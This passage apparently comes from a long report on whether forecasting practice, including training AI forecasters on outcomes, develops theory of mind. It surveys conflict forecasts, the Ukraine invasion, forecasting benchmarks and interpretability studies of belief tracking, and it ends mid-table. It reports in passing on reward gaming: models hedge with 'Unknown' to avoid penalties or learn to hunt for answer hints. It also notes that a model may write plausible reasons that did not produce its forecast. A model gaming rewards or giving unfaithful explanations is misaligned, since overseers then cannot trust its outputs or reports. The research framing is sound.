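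These methods are much weaker when a war begins. Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models tend to miss fighting that breaks out in places that had been peaceful. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, conflictology did slightly worse than predicting no deaths anywhere.

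The status quo forecast also does badly when wars end. Its score of 679 in 2023 must have come mostly from predicting deaths that didn't happen. Hegre and colleagues attribute its bad scores from 2021 to 2023 to new wars, but missing new wars could have added at most 53.5 to the 2023 score, because a forecast of no deaths scores exactly the average death toll, which was 53.5 that year. The most likely source of the error is Ethiopia, where the government and Tigrayan forces made peace in November 2022. The forecasts for 2023 used data from October 2022, when that war was still extremely deadly.

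Both kinds of failure come from decisions to start or stop fighting. News reports might give some warning of such decisions. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) trained language models to predict from news agency reports whether violence would rise or fall, up to three months ahead. The reports contained useful signals, but the models' accuracy differed considerably between escalation and de-escalation.

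### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most experts in Russia and abroad had thought this unlikely, according to *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* (Timofeev, 2022). War on the Rocks collected statements from officials who held similar views. Three days before the invasion, Ukraine's defense minister said that an attack wasn't imminent. Ukrainian leaders may also have wanted to prevent panic, so their public statements aren't good evidence of what they believed.

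In a poll of international relations scholars that opened in mid-December, 56 percent said that within a year Russia would use force against Ukraine's army or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already doing so, though even a small operation would have counted.

Many experts called a Russian invasion of Ukraine "unlikely" without giving a probability, so their forecasts can't be scored. Forecasting websites did record probabilities, and Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the history of its users' combined forecast that Russia would invade in 2022. The Brier scores show how each of these forecasts would have done on its own.

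| Date | Chance of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

Other forecasts also ended with a high probability of invasion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the founder of the betting market Insight Prediction, who regretted that the market's price implied only a 78 percent chance on the eve of the war. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) finished at 89 percent, but the site didn't resolve the question until 28 February, so some may have updated after the invasion started.

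### Troop movements or Putin's beliefs?

Russia's troop buildup was already public when RAND's question opened on 10 December. Ukrainian officials estimated that Russia had more than 90,000 soldiers near the border, and American intelligence reported plans for an invasion with 175,000. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued afterward that this was enough to act on, because Vladimir Putin had invested hugely in being able to invade at a moment's notice. Putin might not have decided yet whether to invade, in which case there was no intention for analysts to discover.

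That is a good argument for preparing for an invasion, but it doesn't give a probability. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back. In the Euphrates dispute from Green's study, Iraq and Syria both sent troops to their border, and Syria then agreed to release more water. A forecaster who treated every such buildup as the start of a war would raise many false alarms. She needs to know the share of similar buildups that led to an invasion, and few past cases resemble this one closely.

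*Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?* reports that American and British news coverage contained signs of the invasion in the year before it happened. To judge whether these signs help predict invasions, we would need to know how often they appear when no invasion follows.

Many of the skeptics reasoned about Putin instead. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) examined their arguments, which typically held that an invasion would do great harm to Russia, its people and its government, and that Putin would therefore not order one. Timofeev points out that the skeptics were largely right about the consequences.

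Analysts who reasoned this way considered what Putin wanted but assumed he saw the risks as they did. Suppose a leader values a quick victory at +10, a long war at −20 and staying at peace at 0. He will expect to gain by attacking if he thinks the chance of a quick victory is above two thirds. An analyst who puts that chance at 30 percent and assumes the leader agrees will predict peace, but the leader will attack if he puts it at 80 percent.

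The analysts had made the same mistake as a child who says that Sally will look for her marble in the box. Giving more weight to Putin's own view of the war would have helped only if they could find out what it was. An analyst who thought the leader equally likely to believe 30 or 80 percent should have forecast a 50 percent chance of war. That forecast is far from certain, but it is much better than calling an invasion improbable.

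False beliefs may not fully explain the invasion. Driedger and Polianskii argue that analysts had underestimated how willing Putin's government had become to take risks and how badly it processed information about Ukraine and the West. A leader who knew the odds but cared less about a long war would also have attacked. The decision to invade fits either account, and Armstrong and Mindermann identified this same problem with inferring what people want from what they do.

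The political writer Richard Hanania did better than the crowd. On 2 February he put the chance of invasion at 65 percent when Metaculus had it at 49, and by 21 February he was at 95 percent to Metaculus's 83. He had expected Russia to fight more single-mindedly than Western countries do, a theory he later called mostly wrong. But he suspects Putin believed it too. If so, Hanania predicted the invasion partly because he shared Putin's mistake about how the war would go. Some American intelligence officials, whose agencies correctly warned of the invasion, also reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

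The invasion is poor evidence that modeling beliefs makes forecasts worse, because the skeptics' mistake was to assume Putin shared their own beliefs. It also isn't strong evidence that modeling beliefs makes forecasts better, since we can't tell from Metaculus's record how many users reasoned from troop deployments and how many from Putin's state of mind. We also can't tell from a single event whether those who gave high probabilities were skilled or just inclined to expect wars.

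### Can AI predict the start of a war?

Recent tests of language models on conflict mostly require them to predict whether existing violence will get worse. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), models receive 60 days of evidence and predict whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed 130 percent of their recent level. The main test covers Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, all of which already had armed conflicts. A model could do well on these questions and still fail to predict an invasion like Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

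Some models did badly even without that difficulty. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two models from 2024 on 660 cases of possible escalation. When the models had to answer from memory, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get relatively little coverage, but violence escalated in only 53 of those cases. Counting each "yes" as a 100 percent forecast gives a Brier score of 0.75, while always answering 25 percent would have scored 0.19. These 210 answers were all the same, so they reflected neither anyone's beliefs nor the base rate. GPT-4o missed every escalation in eight other countries.

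A model can also seem better at predicting a war than it is if its training data describes that war. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this problem by using a war that began after the models' training ended. This is a fairer test of reasoning about a war, but it includes only one outbreak. To find out whether a model can predict when wars start, researchers would also have to test it on crises that ended peacefully.

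## AI forecasters trained on how events turned out

Most of the language models in those tests on wars were general-purpose systems, but in the last two years researchers have also trained models specifically to forecast. A model predicts an event, the researchers check what happened, and they reward the model for accuracy. The four-step argument is about this kind of training, called *outcome-based reinforcement learning*. If practice at forecasting produces a model of minds, these systems should have one.

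They are one kind of *AI forecaster*, a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually using search tools and a set procedure.

### One round of training

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B in roughly these steps:

1. Pick a date and keep only the news articles published by then.
2. Write a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled after that date.
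3. Have the model reason about the question and give a probability, four separate times.
4. Have a second language model, which never sees the forecasts, find out from later articles what happened.
5. Score the four forecasts. Then adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat the better attempts and less likely to repeat the worse ones.

The events have already happened, so training doesn't have to wait for their outcomes. They took place after the model's original training data ends, so the model can't have learned the answers from that data.

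Turtel and colleagues scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Most of the other projects below use the negative of the Brier score, so that a higher reward is better. Suppose the four attempts give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of about −0.25. The update depends on how far each attempt's reward is above or below that average.

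| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Relative to the group | Reward if it doesn't | Relative to the group | Average effect if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.39 | −0.04 | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.16 | −0.49 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.24 | −0.81 | −0.41 | +0.04 |

In this round the update favors 0.9 the most, even if 0.7 was the better forecast. But if events like this one happen 70 percent of the time, 0.7 gains the most on average over many rounds, as the last column shows.

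The reward depends only on the number the model gives. Two attempts that both arrive at 0.7 get the same reward, even if one worked out what a president is afraid of and the other counted similar cases. But the update applies to every word of an attempt's reasoning, so the model will reason about presidents' fears more often if doing so tends to produce better forecasts than the alternatives. This is how the last step of the argument could come true. If counting cases works just as well, training won't favor either habit.

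Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will often be right by luck, and that training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. They mostly used questions with many possible answers instead, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025.

Small technical choices can also distort what a model learns. The usual version of this method divides each result by the spread of rewards in its group. In the table, the spread is about 0.24 if the event happens and 0.29 if it doesn't, so the division gives more weight to the cases where it happens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for this effect in *ALPHABET*. If the model makes these four forecasts equally often, the formula implies that the division raises the forecast that training favors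 from 70 percent to about 73 percent. In their experiments, models trained with the division became overconfident but were about as good as before at picking the most likely outcome.

### What the training improved

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.22 to 0.10.

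That is a large improvement, but the starting point was poor. The untrained model did barely better than answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. About 70 percent of questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No. If that was also true of these 293, answering 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. The model could therefore have made more than half of the improvement just by learning how often such questions resolve No. To get from 0.21 to 0.179, it had to judge which questions were more likely to resolve Yes, and that may or may not have involved thinking about people.

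Ye and colleagues did the most to find out where the gains come from. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and then forecast, asking about each event on several dates before it resolved. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5 percent of the time, up from 41.6 percent. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs higher than the one used here for yes-or-no questions. Compared with training on one date per event, training on several dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

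They then saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to several language models to forecast from. Every model forecast better with the articles found after training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The choice of forecasting model made a bigger difference. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any.

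Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and more than half of that advantage was there before the model had read anything. Better knowledge of base rates or a general habit of caution would produce this pattern. But the result doesn't rule out a better understanding of people, because a model that reads about a leader's threats and judges whether the leader means them is also turning evidence into a probability.

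Training can also change how a model searches. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a version of Qwen3.5 on 2,113 questions from the betting market Polymarket, about 40 percent of them on politics. The model had to find its own evidence. After training, it attempted 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8, because it was less likely to repeat a search that had failed. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also answered nearly every question, up from 79 percent, as one would expect when a refusal scores no higher than a rather bad forecast.

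Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their small model scored 0.254 on new questions, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). But both models did slightly worse than answering 50 percent to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those whose market prices implied a nearly certain outcome, yet the market price still scored 0.189. These results give little reason to think that either model had much insight into the politicians it was asked about.

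When Afifi and colleagues let the models look up the market price, the models' scores improved by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training. No model reliably scored better than the price itself. By copying the price, a forecaster can use the beliefs of thousands of traders without modeling any of them.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on events that had not yet happened. Every evening the models forecast up to 500 events due the next day, and the researchers looked up the results 24 hours later. They discarded about a third of the questions because they couldn't find the answers in time. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration all improved. The models also got better at multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had practiced only on yes-or-no ones. But the researchers didn't block prediction-market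 sites, so the models may partly have learned to look up the odds. Some of the questions also have nothing to do with beliefs, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 to 85°F.

Chandak and colleagues made about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and used them to train OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters. On later questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on three non-forecasting tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, and its long-term forecasts contradicted each other less often.

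Other skills transferred less easily. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 of those to the training data. If practice with one kind of forecasting question doesn't always help with another, we can't assume that forecasting practice improves theory of mind.

The same experiments show why it is risky to assume that a system will learn whatever would be useful. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of cases, because that answer carried no penalty. Adding a reward for correct answers cut that to about 4 percent. Training on an earlier batch of questions that contained hints about the answers made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for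 the hints.

Training on outcomes can also fail. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave small models a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles and trained them on resolved questions. The models learned to answer 50 percent to every question. Levy attributed this to the randomness of single outcomes and had more success rewarding models for matching Polymarket's prices, which taught them to predict what traders collectively believed. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the outcome-based experiments had used the division by spread described above, and that this weakens their results.

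### How close AI forecasters are to the best people

Metaculus runs contests in which a team of AI forecasters, or bots, competes against a team of ten professionals chosen for their past accuracy. The score for each yes-or-no question that resolves Yes is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied. If the bots gave an event a 50 percent chance, the professionals gave it 60 percent, and it happened, the bots would score −18. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for that summer.

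| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have won every time, but the last two margins are small enough to easily be due to chance. In the spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. Individual professionals did better than you would expect from the team scores. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, though only four did in the summer.

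The Metaculus Cup, where bots and the public compete on about fifty questions a season, covers more events that depend on people's decisions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in one 2026 cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer cup on 20 August. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public.

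ForecastBench, the other main comparison, tests AI systems against *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

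Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how people would have done on them, and that estimate becomes less reliable every month. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It applies less to Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season and performed almost equally well.

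Another objection, which some superforecasters make in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that the benchmark's design makes an early AI win likely for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill. Epoch AI explains that some of the questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. A forecaster could answer the market questions by copying the market price. The database questions often resemble those about monthly death tolls in the VIEWS contest, where forecasts that repeated the recent past were hard to beat. An AI system could therefore do well on both kinds of question without knowing much about people.

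These contests also provide little evidence about the effects of outcome-based training, because most of the leading bots are general-purpose models with search tools and instructions written by hobbyists. Among the bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in making their final forecasts. Mantic, whose bot came fourth in the spring, may be an exception, because the company has trained a model on about 10,000 resolved questions. OpenAI may also have used forecasting questions in training its models.

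Metaculus breaks down its spring results by type of question rather than by subject, so they don't directly show whether bots fall behind when outcomes depend on people's decisions. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice ones (−5.0), but better on numerical ones (+3.5). That would fit a weakness in judging people, since recent figures are a good guide to some numerical questions, such as the price of gasoline. But there were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against giving these differences much weight.

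Han and colleagues compared their models' forecasts by subject and found that training helped in most subjects. They took this as a sign that the models had become better at gathering information and reasoning in general. If training helps with forecasting the weather as well as politics, the main reason is unlikely to be that the models understand human minds better.

### How often the answer is no

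In Metaculus's spring contest, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. People tend to write questions about changes that might happen, and most of those changes don't happen by the deadline. The table shows what a forecaster could have scored without reading the questions.

| Forecast for every question | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.33 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 33 percent | 0.22 |

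Predicting No with certainty on every question is a bad strategy, because a third of the questions resolve Yes and those misses are heavily penalized. Leaning toward No is better than having no opinion, but a forecaster who can tell which questions are more likely to resolve Yes can do much better.

Metaculus tells its own bots to favor the status quo. It entered 65 of them in the spring, nearly all with the same instructions but with different language models or search tools. Each bot gets a summary of the news and must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The instructions then include a reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome." Metaculus doesn't ask the bots to consider who will make the decision or what that person believes.

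A bot using these simple instructions with OpenAI's o1 model won the contest among bots in early 2025. The instructions are no longer enough to win, and the best of Metaculus's bots came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Bot makers who responded to the survey mostly recommended better research and simpler designs, and warned about misreading the rules for resolving a question.

The instructions don't stop a model from reasoning about beliefs, either. One of the spring questions was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. To write a scenario in which it does, a model would probably have to come up with a reason OpenAI's managers might want to file. But it could first give a low probability because few companies file in any particular two-month period, and then write the scenario because the instructions require one.

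A bot advised to favor the status quo will tend to be wrong when somebody decides to change it. In February 2022, such a bot would have leaned against a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The same advice would usually have been right about other crises, so this error would hardly have affected the bot's average score over a whole season.

### Two forecasts about Trump and Iran

Afifi and colleagues printed two complete records of AI forecasters' reasoning on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The models could use only information from before 11 June. A meeting counted only if Trump attended in person, and no such meeting took place.

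The trained model started at 15 percent. It noted that Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and it searched for his positions in the 2024 election campaign, apparently overlooking that the election was long past. It concluded from an August 2024 article that Iranian officials didn't expect Trump to negotiate. By then its forecast had dropped to 10 percent, and it soon fell to 8.

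Then it found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 reporting that the two countries were already negotiating, and raised its forecast to 75 percent. According to a fuller summary it read next, mediators in Pakistan were handling the talks and no meeting with Trump himself was planned. It lowered its final forecast to 20 percent, for a Brier score of 0.04.

Claude Opus 4.5 found less, with two of its three searches returning nothing. It relied mainly on reports that talks in February had been indirect and that Trump had said he was ready for an agreement. It estimated the chance at 35 percent and scored 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the market's estimate of 11 percent.

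Both models mentioned what people wanted or expected. The trained model cited Trump's preference for pressure over diplomacy and the Iranians' low expectations, and Claude cited Trump's willingness to make a deal. But the two largest changes in the trained model's forecast came from learning that talks were under way and from checking the rules. Its one clear claim about Iranian officials' beliefs was an inference that they saw no prospect of talks. That claim was nearly two years out of date, and talks had already begun.

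Two records can't show how often AI forecasters reason about beliefs, especially since the researchers picked them as examples. They also don't compare the models fairly, because the trained model could have looked up the market price in this version of the test, though it never did.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, either. Training rewards the final probability and doesn't check whether the explanation led to it. A model could settle on 20 percent from the wording of the question and then write a plausible account of Trump's motives. Researchers could test this by changing the Iranians' low expectations in the record to high ones and leaving everything else alone. A forecast that depended on those expectations should then rise.

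Levy describes a case in which a model relied too heavily on what it had read. The model was asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by a certain date. Another AI had wrongly written in a summary that the ceasefire had already broken down, and the model answered 100 percent. The market price at the time implied a chance of less than 1 percent.

### Testing for theory of mind

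A more direct approach would be to give a model the same theory-of-mind tests before and after it learns to forecast. None of the six training projects described above reports doing this among its main experiments. Chandak and colleagues came closest when they checked whether calibration carried over to other subjects, but their tests were about facts and science.

A before-and-after comparison would also need a control, because a model that learns to reason more carefully may do better on any test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on questions about people's decisions, such as resignations, ceasefires and court filings, and another on questions about the weather and hog prices. Both copies would get the same reward and amount of training. The researchers would then test both on false-belief stories that can't have been in the original model's training data.

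If only the copy that practiced on people improved, that would be good evidence for the last step of the argument. If both copies improved equally, the cause would probably be something more general. If neither improved, the model might still be using theory of mind to forecast. It could have learned the skill earlier, from the human writing in its original training data, and practice at forecasting might only have taught it when to use the skill.

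## Neural networks trained to predict behavior: do they come to represent beliefs?

A network trained only to predict behavior might also learn about beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tested this idea by training a network to predict the moves of simple software agents and then giving it a version of the Sally test.

### Predicting agents in a maze

Each agent moved around a grid maze with a star and four colored objects. It earned the most by going to the star first and then to its favorite object. In the main test, agents could see only two squares in each direction but could remember what they had passed. One time in ten, the four objects changed places just as the agent reached the star. An agent that couldn't see the swap would head back to where its favorite object had been, as Sally goes back to the basket.

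The predicting network, ToMnet, received the whole maze as input, including changes the agent had missed. It used four of the agent's earlier runs and the current run so far to predict what the agent would do next. The researchers did not give it the agent's goals or field of view. They trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

For the Sally test, the researchers steered agents past their favorite object and on to the star. If the objects then swapped places within an agent's view, the agent became much less likely to turn back, but a swap out of view didn't change its next move. ToMnet predicted this pattern, although it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

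Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on a mixture of agents with different fields of view. Its predictions then depended on how far each agent could see, which it had to infer from the agent's past behavior. This counts against the objection that ToMnet had only learned to ignore anything more than two squares from the agent. The pattern also appeared when no objects had changed places during training. A network that predicted agents would head for an object's current location would have done well in that training but failed the test.

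ToMnet may have learned a subtler shortcut that still fits the results: an agent returns to the place where its favorite object was last within the agent's view. Kano and colleagues couldn't rule out a similar rule for apes. In a maze, this rule would make nearly all the same predictions as a model of beliefs, because an agent's beliefs come only from what it has seen, but it would fail for someone who had heard a lie about where the object was.

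Psychologists distinguish an *associative theory of mind*, which maps cues about people directly to their behavior, from a *causal theory of mind*, which treats mental states as causes one could intervene on. A network with a causal theory of mind could predict what an agent would do if someone told the agent that the objects had moved, but the maze experiments didn't test this.

ToMnet also had no output for an agent's beliefs. To add one, the researchers trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. Learning to predict moves had been enough for ToMnet to make predictions that fit agents' false beliefs, but it needed labeled examples to output beliefs explicitly.

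### Changing what a language model has recorded about a character

Better tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but right answers alone can't show how a network reached them, as Hu and colleagues argued with their multiplying machines. Researchers can investigate a neural network more directly than a child or an ape, because they can copy part of its internal activity from one run to another and see how the answer changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B and two other language models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee", and when asked what Bob believes it contains, "unknown."

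According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label for the coffee. When it reaches the question, it uses "second character" and "second container" to find "second drink," then looks up the word that label refers to. The researchers call these steps *lookbacks* because the model returns to information it stored earlier in the text.

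They tested this with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea." They copied the model's internal state at the end of the second story's question into the model's run on the first story. If the copied state contained the word "tea," the model should answer "tea." If it contained only the label "first drink," the model should look up the first drink in the first story and answer "beer," which is wrong for both stories. The result depended on which of the model's layers, or successive stages of processing, they copied.

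| Layers copied | Model's answer | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word itself |

Other stories stated whether the characters could see each other. If Bob can watch Carla, he should know about the coffee. The researchers took the model's internal states for a sentence saying that Bob could see Carla and copied them into a story where he couldn't. This altered only the model's record of who could see whom, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

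These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between the network's activity and a character's beliefs, because a network may contain information it never uses. Changing the information changed the answer as the theory predicted, so in these stories the model's record of what each character knows is one of the causes of its answer.

The experiments cover a narrow range of cases. Each used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly. In the main stories, characters either know what is in a container or don't, and nobody is mistaken about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a more varied set of stories from other researchers. A model could use the same kind of lookup to keep track of which key opens which door, so the mechanism isn't specific to minds.

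People don't need a dedicated brain region to model beliefs, so this last point isn't a serious objection. A bigger gap is that the model answered questions about short stories and might forecast real events differently. Researchers could apply the same method to a forecast by copying the record that a president has read an intelligence report from one news summary to another. If the model's probability of a military strike then changed as expected, the forecast would depend at least partly on what the president knows.

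### When the ability appears in training

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it about people. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examines when this teaches them about false beliefs, by testing copies of the Olmo 2 and Pythia models saved at many points during training. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is watching. The model then completes the sentence "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

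The Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed near chance at every size. The Olmo 2 models were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, also stayed near chance, while those with 7 and 13 billion improved only late in training. Apparently a model needs both enough training text and enough capacity to learn from it.

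Even the largest Olmo 2 model's answers depended heavily on the wording. The table shows how often it favored the original location (the garage in David's case), averaged over the first stage of training.

| Sentence to complete | David was out | David was watching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% | 17.8 points |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% | 7.6 points |

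The word "thinks" shifted the model's answers by 28 to 38 points, more than David's actual knowledge did. A model that followed only what David knew would always choose the garage when he was out and the fridge when he was watching. The effect may arise because writers often say that somebody "thinks" something when it isn't true. The averages include early copies of the model that had learned little, and by the end of this stage of training it was slightly better than chance at predicting where David would go when he was out. Later training to follow instructions improved these predictions further, but the problem with "thinks" remained.

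The model also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with the garage, although Marta had moved the wine herself. It learned to report where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story before it learned to handle false beliefs. But it usually failed to identify who had put the wine in the garage. Working out David's belief from the events requires knowing that, so the model may have reached some of its right answers from other cues.

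These results partly support the four-step argument. Predicting text made the larger models sensitive to beliefs without anyone training them for it. But this took far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime, and the sensitivity was inconsistent. The Olmo 2 models are small by current standards, so the models people now use for forecasting may not be as inconsistent.

Networks can also extend what they learn about one person's beliefs to beliefs about beliefs, which matter in Keynes's contest. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small networks only on questions about where one character thinks an object is. With three possible locations, the main network then correctly answered 56 to 79 percent of questions about what one character thinks another believes. Random guessing would score 33 percent, but a network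 that ignored one of the characters could score higher, because it would be right whenever the two had the same belief. The researchers also gave the networks the correct beliefs during training, so the results don't show that a network can learn about beliefs from behavior alone.

### Sturdier, but not on every story

Small changes to false-belief stories used to make language models fail, but newer models handle them better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models from 2025 that reason step by step before answering. They wrote new stories so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and gave full marks only if both the answer and the explanation were right.

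In some of the stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. A person would realize that Jake knows what he put in the box. When Claude answered without reasoning first, it said Jake would believe the label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

The modified stories came in seven pairs, each with a different kind of change. On five pairs, Claude averaged 100 percent when it reasoned first and 70 percent when it didn't. The other reasoning models scored 85 to 90 percent. On the remaining two pairs, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which scored 50 percent on one.

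In one of those stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase, where it lies in the open, so Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It recognized the type of story and gave the usual answer without checking whether Adu would still believe the flower was on the chest once he walked into the room.

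A forecaster could make the same mistake about a government that had been misinformed but had since learned the truth. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already sometimes find, and doubt that it gives them a new kind of theory of mind. The difference between Claude's two scores fits that view. But 14 stories are too few to show how often such mistakes would happen in real forecasts.

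### Rewarding a model for explaining behavior

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, argue that ordinary prediction training leaves something out. A model that predicts the next word or action learns to go forward from the past to the future. Inferring a mental state means going backward, from what someone did to the belief or goal that caused it. They say that training for prediction doesn't explicitly teach this, so they designed a reward for it:

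1. The model sees what a person has done so far and proposes several hypotheses about what the person believes or wants, with a probability for each.
2. A planning program or a large language model estimates how likely the person's actions would be if each hypothesis were true.
3. The model earns more for favoring hypotheses that make the actions likely and are plausible to begin with.
4. It also earns a bonus for spreading its probability over several hypotheses, which discourages it from settling on one too early.

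For hypotheses numbered i, the reward is

R = Σ_i q_i × ln(L_i × P_i) − Σ_i q_i × ln q_i

where q_i is the probability the model gives the hypothesis, L_i is the likelihood of the observed actions if it is true, and P_i is its plausibility beforehand. The last term is the bonus.

Suppose someone picks up a plate, and the model assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, setting the table and filling the dishwasher. The probability that she would pick up the plate is 0.4 if she is setting the table and 0.1 if she is filling the dishwasher. L × P is then 0.2 for the table and 0.05 for the dishwasher.

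| Probability the model gives to setting the table | Reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | −1.61 |
| 80% | −1.39 |
| 50% | −1.61 |
| 20% | −2.22 |

The model earns the highest reward by giving a probability of 80 percent, which is the correct answer, 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05). Without the bonus, it would earn the most by giving a probability of 100 percent. The reward therefore favors correct probabilities, much like the Brier score, but calculating it doesn't require knowing the person's real goal.

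Zhang and colleagues trained small open models this way and asked them two-choice questions about a character's goals in a grid world and about a character's beliefs and goals in a simulated home.

| Questions | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
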